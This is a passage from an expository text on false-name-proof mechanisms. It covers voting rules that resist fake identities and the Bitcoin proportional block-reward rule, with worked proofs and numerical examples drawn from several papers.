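This works only against people who act alone. If the vote is tied at two each, the harbour's two supporters could each cast one extra vote and raise its chance from 50 to 80 per cent. Each would gain 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that resists such groups, but it is much less responsive. If c is 0.1 and each voter prefers the harbour with a probability between one third and two thirds, then in very large electorates this rule picks the minority's favourite at least 40 per cent of the time.

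### Anonymity as a consequence

Conitzer assumed anonymity, but false-name-proofness can make that assumption unnecessary. In *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) prove that every resolute rule with both properties is anonymous if voters are never indifferent. The result needs only a weak form of false-name-proofness, under which nobody gains by casting extra copies of their own ballot.

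1. Add a copy of Ada's ballot under a new name. By false-name-proofness, the new outcome is no better for her. By participation, it is no worse for the new voter, who has the same preferences. Since Ada is never indifferent between two outcomes, the outcome is the same as before.
2. Now remove her original ballot and keep the copy. By the same reasoning, the outcome again stays the same. So a ballot can move from any name to an unused one without effect.
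3. Any relabelling is a series of such moves, with spare names as temporary places. So no relabelling changes the outcome.

An anonymous rule may depend on how many voters cast each ballot, but Step 1 shows that these rules can depend only on which ballots appear at least once, so none of them can be majority rule. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show that none of these rules is neutral, because for some numbers of voters, every neutral and anonymous rule allows ties.

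Both properties are necessary. Consider the rule that chooses Ada's favourite if she votes and the status quo if she does not. It satisfies participation, but Ben could vote under the name "Ada" and get his favourite. If the rule chose Ada's least preferred alternative instead, nobody would gain by copying a ballot, but Ada would often do better by not voting.

When a group chooses a set of objects, such as facilities for a library, strategy-proofness can take the place of participation. Fioravanti and Massó, in *False-name-proof and Strategy-proof Voting Rules under Separable Preferences*, show that anonymity again follows if every set of objects can win. The rule must then be voting by quota, and each object needs either one vote or everybody's. To see why, suppose one of the facilities is a café that needs q votes when n people vote, where q is more than 1 and less than n. Now suppose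 only n − 1 people vote, and q − 1 of them support the café. If the café loses, a supporter can make it win by voting again under a false name, and if it wins, an opponent can make it lose by doing the same.

1. If q − 1 people vote for the café, it fails. One of them could cast a second vote for it, and this must not help. So q votes out of n + 1 must not be enough.
2. If q people vote for the café, it passes. One of its opponents could cast a second vote against it, and this must not help either. So q votes out of n + 1 must be enough, which contradicts step 1.

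These are also the quotas least open to manipulation when preferences are not separable. Under them, a person with a hundred accounts has the same power as a person with one.

Medians fail for a similar reason. If the committee chooses the median of its members' ideal book budgets, the member with the lowest ideal can pull the outcome down with extra votes. Fioravanti and Massó report a theorem by Todo and colleagues for single-peaked preferences. The only efficient and anonymous rules that resist every kind of extra vote take the median of the n peaks and n − 1 copies of one fixed point. If the fixed point is 0.5 and the peaks are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the outcome is 0.5. If all the peaks are on one side of 0.5, the outcome is the peak nearest to it. The number of people who share a peak again makes no difference.

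Protection against duplicate ballots alone is weak, because one person can still submit several different ballots. Bonifacio and Fioravanti use a rule that chooses an object if it appears on more than half of the different ballots, however many people cast each one. Suppose Ada wants only the café and a hundred others want nothing. The café is on one of the two different ballots, so it fails. If Ada also submits a ballot for the café and the garden, the café is on two of three different ballots and passes. The garden fails, so Ada gets exactly what she wants.

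### Rewards in proportion to computing power

The number of accounts a person holds need not affect the outcome if a rule counts something that opening another account does not provide. Bitcoin, a digital currency without a central authority, records payments in blocks. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by guessing solutions to a puzzle, and the first to succeed receives a fixed reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power. Anybody can mine under several names, but splitting their computing power among those names leaves their total chance unchanged.

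Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, prove that the proportional rule is the only one that meets four conditions when miners care only about their average reward:

- Symmetry: the rewards depend on computing power and not on names.
- The rule always pays out the whole reward.
- Nobody gains by splitting into several miners.
- No group can merge and share its reward in proportion to power so that every member gains.

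Suppose Ada has three units of computing power and Ben has two.

1. If five miners had one unit each, symmetry would give each of them 1/5 of the reward.
2. Now let two of these miners merge into one with two units, while the other three stay separate. If the merged miner received more than 2/5, the two would gain by merging. If it received less, it would gain by splitting. So it receives 2/5, and the other three, who are alike, receive 1/5 each.
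3. Let those three merge as well. By the same argument, the miner with three units receives 3/5, which leaves 2/5 for the other.

The proof uses symmetry only to give equal rewards to miners with equal power. The conditions on splitting and merging determine all the other rewards.

Other formulas violate one of these conditions. Under rewards proportional to the square of computing power, miners with 1, 1 and 2 units receive 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. If the first two merge, they receive half the reward, or 1/4 each. Under rewards proportional to the square root, two miners with four units each receive half, but either could raise its share to 2/3 by splitting into four one-unit identities. Leshno and Strack (2020), in *Bitcoin*, also find that any anonymous scheme that gives miners no reason to consolidate or assume fake identities must match Bitcoin's.

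Both papers prove that no scheme works if miners dislike risk. Chen and colleagues consider rules that give the whole reward to one miner. Suppose two equal miners each win with probability q. If they merge, they must win with probability at least 2q, since otherwise a miner of their combined size would gain by splitting. Each then gets half of the reward at least twice as often, which anyone who dislikes risk would prefer. Most Bitcoin miners join pools, and the largest pool held about 20 per cent of all computing power in 2019. The incentive to merge disappears if the system divides each reward among all miners in proportion to their measured contributions.

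The proportional rule treats units of computing power alike, but people can own very different numbers of units. *Tullock Contests in the Wild* (Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden, 2025) describes how differences in cost lead to concentration. Suppose there are many potential miners, and a unit of power costs the lowest-cost miner 1/2, the next 2/3, the next 3/4 and so on. In equilibrium only the seven lowest-cost miners mine, and the first has about 43 per cent of the power. Its cost per unit is 57 per cent of the seventh miner's, but it wins more than 60 times as many blocks.
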